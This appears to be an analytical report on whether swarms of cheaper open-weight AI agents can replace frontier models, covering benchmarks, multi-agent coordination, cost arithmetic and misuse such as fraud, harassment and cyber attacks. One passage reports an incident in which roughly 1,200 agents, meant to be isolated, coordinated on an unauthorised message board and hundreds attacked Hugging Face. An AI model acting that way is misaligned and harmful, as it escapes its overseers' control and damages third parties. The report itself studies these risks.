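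A few months can make a large difference on the longest tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which AISI planted no route in, so the agent has to do its own security research and invent techniques. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every run they completed. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and used 73 million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although Kimi K3's developers had named it one of the two most powerful closed models as recently as July.

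If open-weight models now perform like closed models from last summer, more runs would not enable them to complete this kind of task, although no open-weight model's result on this network is known. The test also had weaknesses that made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

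### Long tasks outside security

MirrorCode, a programming benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, allows some of the largest budgets of any test. For its current rankings, Epoch AI allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its own version against visible tests, but it succeeds only if that version also passes hidden tests.

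These conditions suit long runs because the agent gets reliable feedback throughout. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, a job that would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions failed one test out of 2,001. An agent worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days. The models had probably seen some of the original programs in training, so the scores may be too high.

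Even with such budgets, success rates varied by model. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all closed models. Every model could reliably rebuild the small programs. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar tool. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run. Older models still can't rebuild the larger programs when given plenty of time and an almost exact checker, which suggests that some tasks are beyond weaker models even with large budgets.

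METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that a model completes half the time, are limited evidence about open-weight models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases entirely. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months comes from trends fitted to METR's data. In that fit, the horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones within about a year. That forecast depends on the 5.5-month figure. METR's own plot showed the horizon of closed models doubling about every four months, and at that rate open-weight models are barely catching up.

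One informal analysis of METR's data supports substitution. In *louismegatron's shortform*, louismegatron calculated that running a Chinese model twice matches the American model that led at about the same time, and costs less. *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* sets out the same calculation and finds one exception, when Kimi K2 Thinking is compared with Opus 4.5 on tasks that Opus completes half the time. On such tasks, two runs of a weaker model match Opus if each run has a 29% chance of success and the runs are independent.

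However, METR's repeated runs of the same task usually have the same outcome, so a second run adds much less than the formula predicts. The calculation also uses METR's older data, because the newer version contained no Chinese models at the time.

Some evidence suggests that open-weight models can sustain long work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 beat every other model, open or closed, on PostTrainBench, a test of long-running programming. The Decoder describes GLM-5.2's predecessor, GLM-5.1, as able to refine its strategy over hundreds of rounds, and repeats a claim that it built a Linux desktop in eight hours. Kimi K3's developers say that it designed and checked a computer chip in a single 48-hour run. These demonstrations show that such a run can succeed, but not how often. They also come from programming and chip design, where an agent can use software to check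 at every stage whether its work functions.

Feedback is scarcer in work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. For one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful.

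## Dividing one task among many agents

An owner can split a task into pieces that weak agents can each complete and give them to different agents, instead of relying on one long run. Each agent then has much less to keep in its context window.

### Planning, assigning, working and merging

*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models manage other agents, describes a common arrangement called an agent swarm. One agent, the coordinator, splits the goal into subtasks. It creates an agent for each subtask and gives that agent instructions, tools and sometimes a different model. These agents work separately, many at the same time, and report back to the coordinator, which merges their results.

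Each stage can go wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 types of failure in three categories, based on a study of seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks with the help of six expert annotators. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about 42% of the failures were specification problems, such as ambiguous instructions and badly defined roles, while 37% arose between agents and 21% came from poor checking of results.

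Suppose a swarm is building an online shop. At the planning stage, the coordinator may ignore one of the owner's requirements, or fail to decide whether the software should store prices in pounds or pence. At the assignment stage, an agent that receives an unclear instruction may guess instead of asking. The agent writing the product catalogue might then use pounds while the agent writing the payment page uses pence.

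While working separately, agents can repeat steps, lose track of earlier messages, drift from their subtasks or withhold information that another agent needs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same list to classify its own agents' failures and found that repeated steps made up 15.7% and withheld information only 0.8%.

When merging results, the coordinator may stop too early or approve a faulty result. It may also assign a subtask and then ignore the answer, which *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) calls delegation without integration. The online shop's catalogue and payment page might each pass their own tests, yet the finished shop might charge customers a hundredth of the right price.

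Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not solve these problems. They compared groups of agents to human institutions, writing that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). If they are right, the owner of a group of weak agents could prevent many failures by improving the harness. However, they studied older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and current models may fail in different ways.

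### How much time extra agents can save

Amdahl's law, which comes from the design of parallel computers, gives the largest speed-up that dividing a task can achieve. Let s be the share of the work that has to happen in sequence, such as planning and merging, and let N agents divide the rest equally. The group is then faster than a single agent by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a fifth of the work is sequential (s = 0.2), ten agents are 3.6 times as fast as one, and a hundred agents are 4.8 times as fast. No number of agents gives more than a fivefold speed-up, because the sequential fifth still takes just as long.

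This limit can rule out substitution if weak agents are also slow. With s = 0.2, if a weak agent takes three times as long as a frontier agent on the same task, six weak agents would finish at the same time as one frontier agent. If a weak agent takes five times as long, no number of them would finish that soon. The law also assumes that the weak agents can do every part of the work, including the planning.

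Coordination takes time as well. Suppose each agent adds coordination time equal to 0.5% of the time a single agent would need for the whole task. The fastest group then has about 13 agents and is 3.1 times as fast as one agent. A group of 100 is only 1.4 times as fast, and a group of 160 is slightly slower than a single agent.

The cost per agent can rise as the group grows. If all the agents can talk to each other, there are N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 28 for 8 agents and 496 for 32. Sending all messages through a coordinator reduces this to one connection per worker, but the coordinator has to read every message.

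In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) measured how token use changes with the number of agents in a group. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book about software projects, which observed that adding programmers can slow a project down. Groups of 1 to 32 agents running on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, built eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent fell as groups grew to about eight agents, then rose.

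However, eight agents may not be the best group size. A single agent used the fewest tokens to build each application, and total token use rose with every increase in the number of agents. This part of the study did not measure whether larger groups built better applications or finished sooner.

In a separate test on five applications, Wu and colleagues compared Claude Code, a coding agent that works alone, with a group of agents under a coordinator. The group delivered 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code delivered 82.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few applications. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the group took a third longer.

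### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which they extended in 2026. It covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and way of organizing the agents. The nine models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompts and tools stayed the same throughout.

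Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. A team normally had three agents, not counting any coordinator. In an independent team, the agents did not communicate, and the harness just joined their outputs. In a peer team, they debated their answers. In a coordinated team, the coordinator assigned the work and checked what came back. A hybrid team had a coordinator but also allowed some direct contact between workers.

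The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent team | Coordinated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
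| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

Coordinated teams did 81% better than single agents on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and covered less material.

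The results were worst on PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Success rates were 70% lower for independent teams than for a single agent, and 39% lower even for the best kind of team.

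On the other four benchmarks, the best kind of team was at most a few points better than a single agent. Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was close to zero.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent if the single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks, probably because there is less left to gain while coordination still takes as much effort. This threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of cases on the software and command-line benchmarks. The journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, presents the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal principle.

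That caution is justified because the threshold comes from one term in a statistical model, the single agent's score multiplied by the size of the team. That term is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. There are also exceptions, such as office tasks, where peer teams raised the score from 62.9% to 66.4%.

If the threshold does hold, weaker agents are more likely to gain from working in a team. Where a frontier agent succeeds 60% of the time and a lagging one 30%, only the lagging one would be likely to improve. A similar pattern appeared in one of the study's additional tests, on web research, where Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 34% alone and 48% in a coordinated team, while GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone. But the Gemini team's 3-point lead over a single GPT-5.2 agent could be chance, and GPT-5.2 also reached 48% in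 a team. The two models had equal scores on the study's index of general capability, so the team made up for Gemini's weakness at one kind of task rather than for lower overall capability.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also used the agents' records to estimate how much each arrangement amplifies errors, measured by the extra work the errors cause. Compared with a single agent, the factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for peer teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for coordinated teams. However, independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents (63% compared with 53%).

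Coordinators can catch some mistakes before they reach the final result, but the independent teams had no coordinator or checker.

The study was designed to give teams and single agents equal computation, but its figures suggest that it did not fully succeed. Teams whose agents communicated had about the same overall success rate as single agents but only a third to a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used three to five times as many tokens. This larger budget may explain part of the teams' gain on financial analysis, and it makes their losses on PlanCraft more striking.

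### Weak workers under a strong planner

Another option is to use a strong model only for planning and weaker models for the rest. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried this on web research. A team scored 19% with GPT-5 as coordinator and GPT-5 nano as workers, compared with 34% when GPT-5 filled both roles. A team with Gemini 2.5 Pro as coordinator and Gemini 2.0 Flash as workers scored 18%, compared with 37% when Gemini 2.5 Pro filled both roles.

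Reversing the roles gave slightly better results (21% and 23%), so strong workers seemed to matter at least as much as a strong coordinator. Two Claude models showed the same pattern. In web research, the workers do the searching and decide what is relevant, and a good plan can't make up for a worker that overlooks the answer.

Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, had more success with cheap workers. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a July 2026 experiment in which the company's swarm rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code, tests, working copy of SQLite or internet access.

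Planners only split the goal into pieces and pass them to workers, who only write the code for their own piece. This keeps the planners' context from filling up with programming details and lets each worker use all of its context for a narrow task. Lin suspects that this division helps the swarm more than running agents in parallel does.

Cursor graded the results with millions of database queries that were hidden from the swarm. The table combines these results with the costs reported in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

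| Planner | Worker | Cost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,153 | graded informally |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | $20,057 | graded informally |

The four fully graded swarms scored between 73% and 85% after four hours and later reached 100%. With Opus 4.8 as the planner, using Composer 2.5 instead of Opus for the workers cut the cost by about three quarters. The saving was large because workers handled at least 69% of the tokens in every run, and usually more than 90%. In the cheapest run, the workers cost $411 in total, about half as much as the planner.

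The run with the cheaper planner was not always the cheaper run overall. Fable 5 costs roughly twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so many fewer tokens that its planning cost slightly less. Its whole run was still more expensive because its workers needed several times as many tokens as those under Opus.

### What changed between Cursor's two swarms

Cursor also gave the task to its previous swarm, with the same models and time limit. The old swarm scored between 11% and 77%, so the improvement came from the harness. With Grok 4.5, the old swarm produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts (incompatible changes by different agents to the same file) before Cursor paused it in its second hour. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

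Some planners in the old swarm duplicated each other's work without knowing it. That swarm split the program into 54 packages, including three for the database's query language, while the new swarm used nine. Cursor now has planners make design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents, so that no two planners settle the same question separately. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Several reviewers, each given different information about the work, look for mistakes.

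Test scores don't measure all of the improvement. With Fable 5 planning, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of code for the database engine, while the new one wrote 9,908. The longer program would be much harder to maintain.

These changes to the harness do not depend on a particular model, so somebody could try them with open-weight models, though they may need adjusting for each one. Cursor wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.5, but its runs went out of control and Cursor had no time to adapt the prompts.

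### Whether the experiment replaced the frontier agent

Every mix of models Cursor tested had a frontier model as the planner. Grok 4.5 is the closest to an exception because it is relatively cheap and did both the planning and the delegated work, but Cursor calls it a frontier model too. Cursor never used Composer 2.5 as a planner. The experiment therefore shows that a frontier model can delegate most of the work, but not whether cheaper models could have done the task without one.

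Lin argues that only a few steps in a large task need frontier intelligence, such as dividing the task into pieces at the start and making the main design decisions. This greatly reduces the cost of a large project for someone who can pay for a frontier planner, but someone with only weaker models would lack the intelligence those steps need. The frontier developer can also monitor or refuse requests to the planner, although the project's purpose may be hard to infer from individual requests.

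The workers were not especially weak either. The Decoder reports that Composer 2.5 performs about as well as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on benchmarks. This may explain why cheap workers did much better here than in Kim, Gu and colleagues' test, where the gap between coordinator and workers was larger. Workers also get more help in programming, because a compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code.

According to The Decoder, Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. An open-weight model with further training was therefore good enough to carry out a frontier model's plan.

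Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, and its parent company, SpaceX, also owns Grok. Lin describes only one run of the new swarm for each mix, so the differences between mixes may be partly luck. The models could not consult SQLite's public source code during the experiment, but they had probably seen it during training, so a less familiar program would be a harder test of the planner.

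### Training agents to cooperate

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (Ho and Denain, 2025) argues that groups of agents will become much more common. Ho and Denain believe that most economically relevant tasks can be split into subtasks that need little shared context, though they call the exact share an open problem. Agents can work on such subtasks at the same time and exchange information when necessary.

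Ho and Denain's main example is Anthropic's Claude Research, in which a lead agent assigns searches to other agents. It did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Ho and Denain expect the higher cost to be worthwhile for valuable work such as programming.

In 2025, developers usually fixed the agents' roles in advance, and the prompt for Claude Research specified how many agents to create. Ho and Denain expected that models would instead be trained, through trial and error, to decide when to create other agents and how to divide work among them.

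Moonshot has since trained an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, to coordinate a swarm of agents, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). During training, the coordinator could create another agent as one of its actions. Moonshot reports swarms of up to 100 agents that take up to 1,500 steps in total. For the next version, K2.6, it gives limits of 300 agents and 4,000 steps.

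At those limits, each agent takes only about 13 to 15 steps on average. Such short subtasks suit weaker agents, whose errors accumulate faster over a long run. But these figures describe only the size of the swarm and don't measure the quality of its work. Kimi K2.5 is still important to the argument for substitution, because its owner doesn't need a frontier model to divide up a task. It is uncertain how good its plans are, because it has to work out the division itself, unlike the agents in the Towers of Hanoi experiment.

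Agents that work well alone may not work well together. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents were told to cooperate and lost nothing by helping others, and found that more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. A weaker model could therefore cooperate as well as a frontier model, but it would still be worse at its own share of the work.

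The largest known case of agents organising themselves involved frontier agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The incident shows that frontier agents can coordinate in large numbers without anyone assigning them roles, but no comparable case involving only weaker agents is known.

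## Cost per result, and tasks where volume alone counts

Whether many weak attempts are a better buy than a few strong ones depends on how often each kind succeeds and what it costs. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, combine the two in one number. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c its cost in dollars. A budget of B dollars buys B/c attempts. If they are independent, the chance that all of them fail is

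(1 − p)^(B/c) = e^(−Bv), where v = −ln(1 − p) / c

The option with the highest v therefore gives the best chance of at least one success. Mixing options doesn't help on a single task, because moving a dollar from an option with a lower v to one with a higher v always lowers the chance that every attempt fails.

In the hypothetical example below, a frontier attempt costs $85 and a weak attempt costs $5. The last column gives the chance of at least one success for $170, which buys 2 frontier attempts or 34 weak ones.

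| Option | Success rate per attempt | v | Chance of success for $170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier agent, $85 | 60% | 0.0108 | 84% |
| Weak agent, $5 | 10% | 0.0211 | 97% |
| Weak agent, $5, harder task | 1% | 0.0020 | 29% |

The weak agent is the better buy if it succeeds in more than about 5.2% of its attempts. Its price is the same in both rows, so a low price alone doesn't make it the better buy.

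The rule applies to an owner who has a fixed budget and wants the best chance of success. An owner who wants to minimize average spending and stops at the first success should instead compare c/p, the average cost per success. The two measures agree when success rates are low but can disagree when they are high. For example, attempts that cost $10 and succeed half the time cost $20 per success on average, while attempts that cost $25 and succeed 90% of the time cost about $28. But if the owner has $100 to spend, the $25 attempts all fail once in 10,000 cases, compared with about once in 1,000 for the $10 attempts.

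The calculation also assumes that the budget covers many attempts and that the owner knows p for the task. With many tasks of unknown difficulty, using both kinds of agent can be best. Suppose that, on each attempt, a weak agent has a 50% chance of solving any of 50 tasks and no chance of solving another 50, while a frontier agent has a 90% chance of solving any of the 100. At the prices above, one frontier attempt per task costs $8,500 and solves 90 tasks on average. Giving the weak agent up to three attempts at each task, and then the frontier agent one attempt at each unsolved task, solves about 94 for roughly $6,000. This requires a reliable way to check solutions, and an owner who has only weak agents can't do it.

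### Short attempts against long runs

Dong and Shigida tested the rule on 216 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, with at most $2 per problem. One method repeatedly asked a model for a complete program, starting fresh each time. Another spent the whole budget on one run of SWE-agent, a harness that lets the model write, run and debug code. A third split the budget among three SWE-agent runs. A program counted as correct if it passed the website's own judge.

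The repeated single requests solved more problems than either use of the agent at every budget, on both easy and hard problems and with every model tested. They also did better for the same number of model calls. On a problem that Dong and Shigida studied closely, the cost of an agent's run grew roughly with the square of the number of calls, because the model had to reread a longer record with each call. Some agents also kept adjusting an approach that could not work.

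The same rule applies to deciding when to stop a run and start again. If a $10 run succeeds 20% of the time and a $40 run succeeds 50% of the time, four short runs are better than one long run because they have a 59% chance of at least one success. If the long run succeeds 70% of the time, it is the better choice.

The experiment compares ways of using the same model, so it doesn't show that a weaker model can replace a stronger one. It also used only one agent harness. Contest problems suit short attempts because the problem statement contains everything the model needs, but McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a large budget helped much less on real software projects.

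### What an attempt costs

In its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, AISI reported that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore costs about as much as two GLM-5.2 runs or seventy DeepSeek runs.

If a closed model at that price finished an attack in 60% of its runs, GLM-5.2 would have to finish it in about 39% of its runs to match the closed model's cost per completed attack, and DeepSeek in only 1.3%. Those seventy runs are worth little if DeepSeek's true rate is 0.1%, and AISI gave each model only ten runs on its main network, far too few to distinguish 0.1% from 1.3%. DeepSeek's poor average progress on that network gives little reason to expect the higher rate.

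AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek. Neither model needs retries on these tasks, so the one that is cheaper per attempt is also cheaper per solved task. The figures don't cover tasks that only the stronger model solves reliably.

These are the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. The provider matters a great deal for DeepSeek because an agent rereads much of the same text at every call, and DeepSeek charges very little for text its servers have recently processed. Its normal price for reading a million tokens was $0.435, according to Codersera's *Kimi K2.6 vs DeepSeek V4 vs GLM-5.1* (2026). A host that charged this for every token would bill at least $43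 for the same run, about as much as GLM-5.2 costs.

CAISI compared the costs of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar overall ability, on tasks that both solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. DeepSeek then permanently cut its prices in May to a quarter of what it charged at launch. At the new price it would have been cheaper on all seven, by 65% to 88%, if OpenAI's price stayed the same. A cost comparison can therefore go out of date within weeks even if neither model changes.

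The cheapest open-weight models are usually not the ones closest to the frontier. The table gives the average cost per task in July 2026 on the Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Model | Weights | Cost per task | Attempts for the price of one by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $1.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $1.04 | 1.7 |
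| Kimi K3 | Open | $0.94 | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $0.32 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.04 | 45 |

Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in the table, cost almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone who wants dozens of attempts for the price of one has to accept a weaker model. Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, pointed out that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about $0.028 per task on the same company's tests, while the models that scored higher cost between $0.40 and $3, at least fourteen times as much.

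Closed developers compete on price too. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two new closed models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, occupied most of the score-cost frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost. Someone who cares only about the price of a result may therefore do best with a closed model. Open weights still appeal to an owner who wants to avoid supervision, even if they cost more.

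### What the token price leaves out

A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them. Kimi K3's tokens cost 40% less than those of Claude Opus 5. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*, Kimi K3 at its highest effort setting scores 44 and costs $2.00 per task, while Opus 5 at medium effort scores 45 and costs $2.19. The saving per task is only 9%, which means Kimi K3 used roughly 50% more tokens to reach almost the same score.

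On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations, Kimi K3 cost $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8. In July, only Claude Fable 5 scored higher than Kimi K3, but it took Kimi K3 an average of 56 minutes to complete a task, about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5. This was partly because Moonshot's own service was slow. At that pace, 22 attempts in a row would take almost 21 hours.

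Running a model without a host's service requires expensive hardware. Dugan (2026), in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, estimates that the cheapest suitable server, with eight specialised chips, rents for about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month. A heavy user who buys 50 million tokens a month from a host pays at most $750, so renting a server for one such user costs nearly 40 times as much. Renting a server becomes cheaper with more than about 40 such users, or one user with more than 40 busy agents. Dugan works for DigitalOcean, which sells both hosted tokens and server rental.

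Buying servers is harder still. Featherless, which also sells hosting, puts the price of one server with eight older-model chips at $320,000 to $420,000, and Kimi K3 needs two such servers at its normal precision.

Running a swarm of agents is thus one of the few uses that justify the cost of a private server, because the agents share it. Dugan estimates that one server can handle about 40 requests at once if each uses the longest context the model accepts, and about 300 if each uses an eighth of that. A short project does not need a month's rent. If a provider rented out the server for a weekend at the same hourly rate, it would cost about $1,800. Many individuals could afford that, although they would still need the skill to set up the server, which somebody else would own.

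Checking results can cost more than the tokens. If the owner pays r dollars to review each attempt, the cost in the rule becomes c + r. If an expert charges $50 per review, a DeepSeek run costs about $51 and an Opus run $135, so Opus costs less than three times as much instead of seventy times. To match a closed model that succeeds 60% of the time, DeepSeek would need to succeed in 29% of its runs instead of 1.3%. Making its tokens free would hardly change this, because the review makes up nearly all the cost of a DeepSeek run.

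Automatic checks remove most of the cost of reviewing results. This is one reason cheap models are more useful for tasks with a good test suite than for legal advice or research plans, where an expert must read every extra attempt. Skipping the review also saves money, but it is careless.

Individuals and organisations therefore face different limits. An individual usually can't buy the hardware for the largest open-weight models, but can afford a fair number of attempts through a host. Their time to read the results is then the tighter limit. An organisation can share a server among many agents and run them day and night. Its spending on tokens and reviewers rises with the number of tasks, and the token bill can be large even for one project, as it was when Cursor rebuilt SQLite. A well-funded criminal group or intelligence service may care little about these sums but be short of people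 who can judge the results.

### When output per dollar decides

The owner of an additive task needs many acceptable results rather than one brilliant one. If an agent produces an acceptable result with probability p at a cost of c dollars per attempt, then on average it produces p/c acceptable results per dollar. Suppose a cheap agent writes a usable sales message 80% of the time for $0.04, and a frontier agent does so 95% of the time for $1.80. The cheap agent produces 20 usable messages per dollar and the frontier agent about half a message, a ratio of nearly forty to one. If a bad message does little harm, the owner can send them all without sorting them.

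For much ordinary office work, such as sorting customer emails or summarising documents, volume is nearly all that counts. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate AI work doesn't require the smartest model. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering developers hundreds of models. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and token use exaggerates the share of cheap models because a dollar buys more of their tokens. Still, the ranking shows that many customers already prefer volume to the highest quality.

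The same arithmetic applies to some harmful work, including spam, fake reviews and fraudulent messages. The sender of a fraudulent message doesn't have to check whether it is convincing, because they learn which messages worked from the replies.

Other costs can erase the cheap agent's advantage here too. If each message in the example also needed $1 worth of fake accounts and addresses, the cheap agent would produce only 2.3 times as many usable messages per dollar as the frontier agent. If these cost $10 per message, the frontier agent would produce slightly more per dollar. Making fake identities more expensive therefore reduces the total volume and weakens the case for using the cheapest model.

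### Mass persuasion

Political manipulation is the most widely discussed harm that might depend on volume. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, describes a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

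The article separates documented trends from projections, and much of what it describes is still a projection. One operator might run thousands of fake personas that join online communities and slowly make an opinion look more popular than it is. The swarm could also test huge numbers of slightly different messages and spread the most effective ones. Schroeder and colleagues call these routes to harm conditional because they depend on how platforms recommend and moderate posts and on how the public responds.

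The observed evidence is more limited. Language models have changed deeply held beliefs in laboratory experiments. Deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has published copies of the same articles on hundreds of websites with few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are meant to be collected as training text for language models. None of these observations measures how a coordinated swarm affects public opinion.

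An earlier campaign run by people gives some reason to doubt that volume is enough. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency spread political messages on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the campaign shows the limits of human labour, which AI could remove, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. But the concentration of its audience suggests another limit, because a second thousand posts can reach the same readers as the first. If the main limit is readers' attention, cheaper writing helps less than a better choice of audience or a more convincing argument, and a stronger model may be better at both.

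Harassment demands much less from each agent than changing a voter's mind, so a lagging model would probably be good enough. A swarm that sends abuse to a journalist or politician doesn't have to convince anybody, and each message adds to the pressure. Schroeder and colleagues expect that targets might withdraw from public life before a platform could tell the campaign from real criticism, though this is also a forecast.

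### Many weak agents against a few strong ones

Unlike the tasks so far, a task with an opponent can get harder while the agents work on it. In a simple hypothetical contest, 1,000 weak agents each have a 2% chance per day of stealing $100, while one strong agent has a 50% chance per day of stealing $4,000. Each side takes $2,000 a day on average. The weak agents' total rarely differs from that by more than about $900, whereas the strong agent gets nothing on half of the days. With fixed probabilities like these, some number of weak agents can always match the strong agent's average.

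The probabilities would not stay fixed, though. If all the weak agents are copies of one model, they are likely to use the same tricks. A defender who blocks the trick they rely on can cut every agent's chance of success from 2% to zero at once, and running more agents would not help. The weak side keeps its advantage only if there are many targets and some of them stay unprotected. If 1% of 100,000 companies don't install a fix, an attacker with cheap agents still has 1,000 targets, and searching for them is additive work.

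Defenders also have a lead in models, which Kimi K3 did not close in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. The lead helps only defenders who use it, and a small clinic may have nobody to make the repairs that a large bank might finish within days. AISI says the time to prepare is short and repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security as well as AI defences.

Better models protect less against manipulation. Schroeder and colleagues explain why well-meaning swarms can't simply cancel out malicious ones. Online platforms often reward outrage and fear, and honest campaigners can't impersonate people or exploit their emotions. If defenders reply with masses of messages, they may also drown out the human discussion they want to protect. The article therefore recommends detecting coordinated accounts and making fake identities more expensive.

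Running costs also limit large groups of weak agents, especially agents that must cover their own costs. At Dugan's prices, a server shared by 40 agents costs about $0.95 per agent per hour, so the 1,000 thieves in the example would cost $22,800 a day and bring in $2,000. If they could work with very short contexts, about 600 might fit on a server, and the two servers needed would cost roughly $1,800 a day. The group would then barely break even, and only if the agents still worked fast enough with so many on each server.

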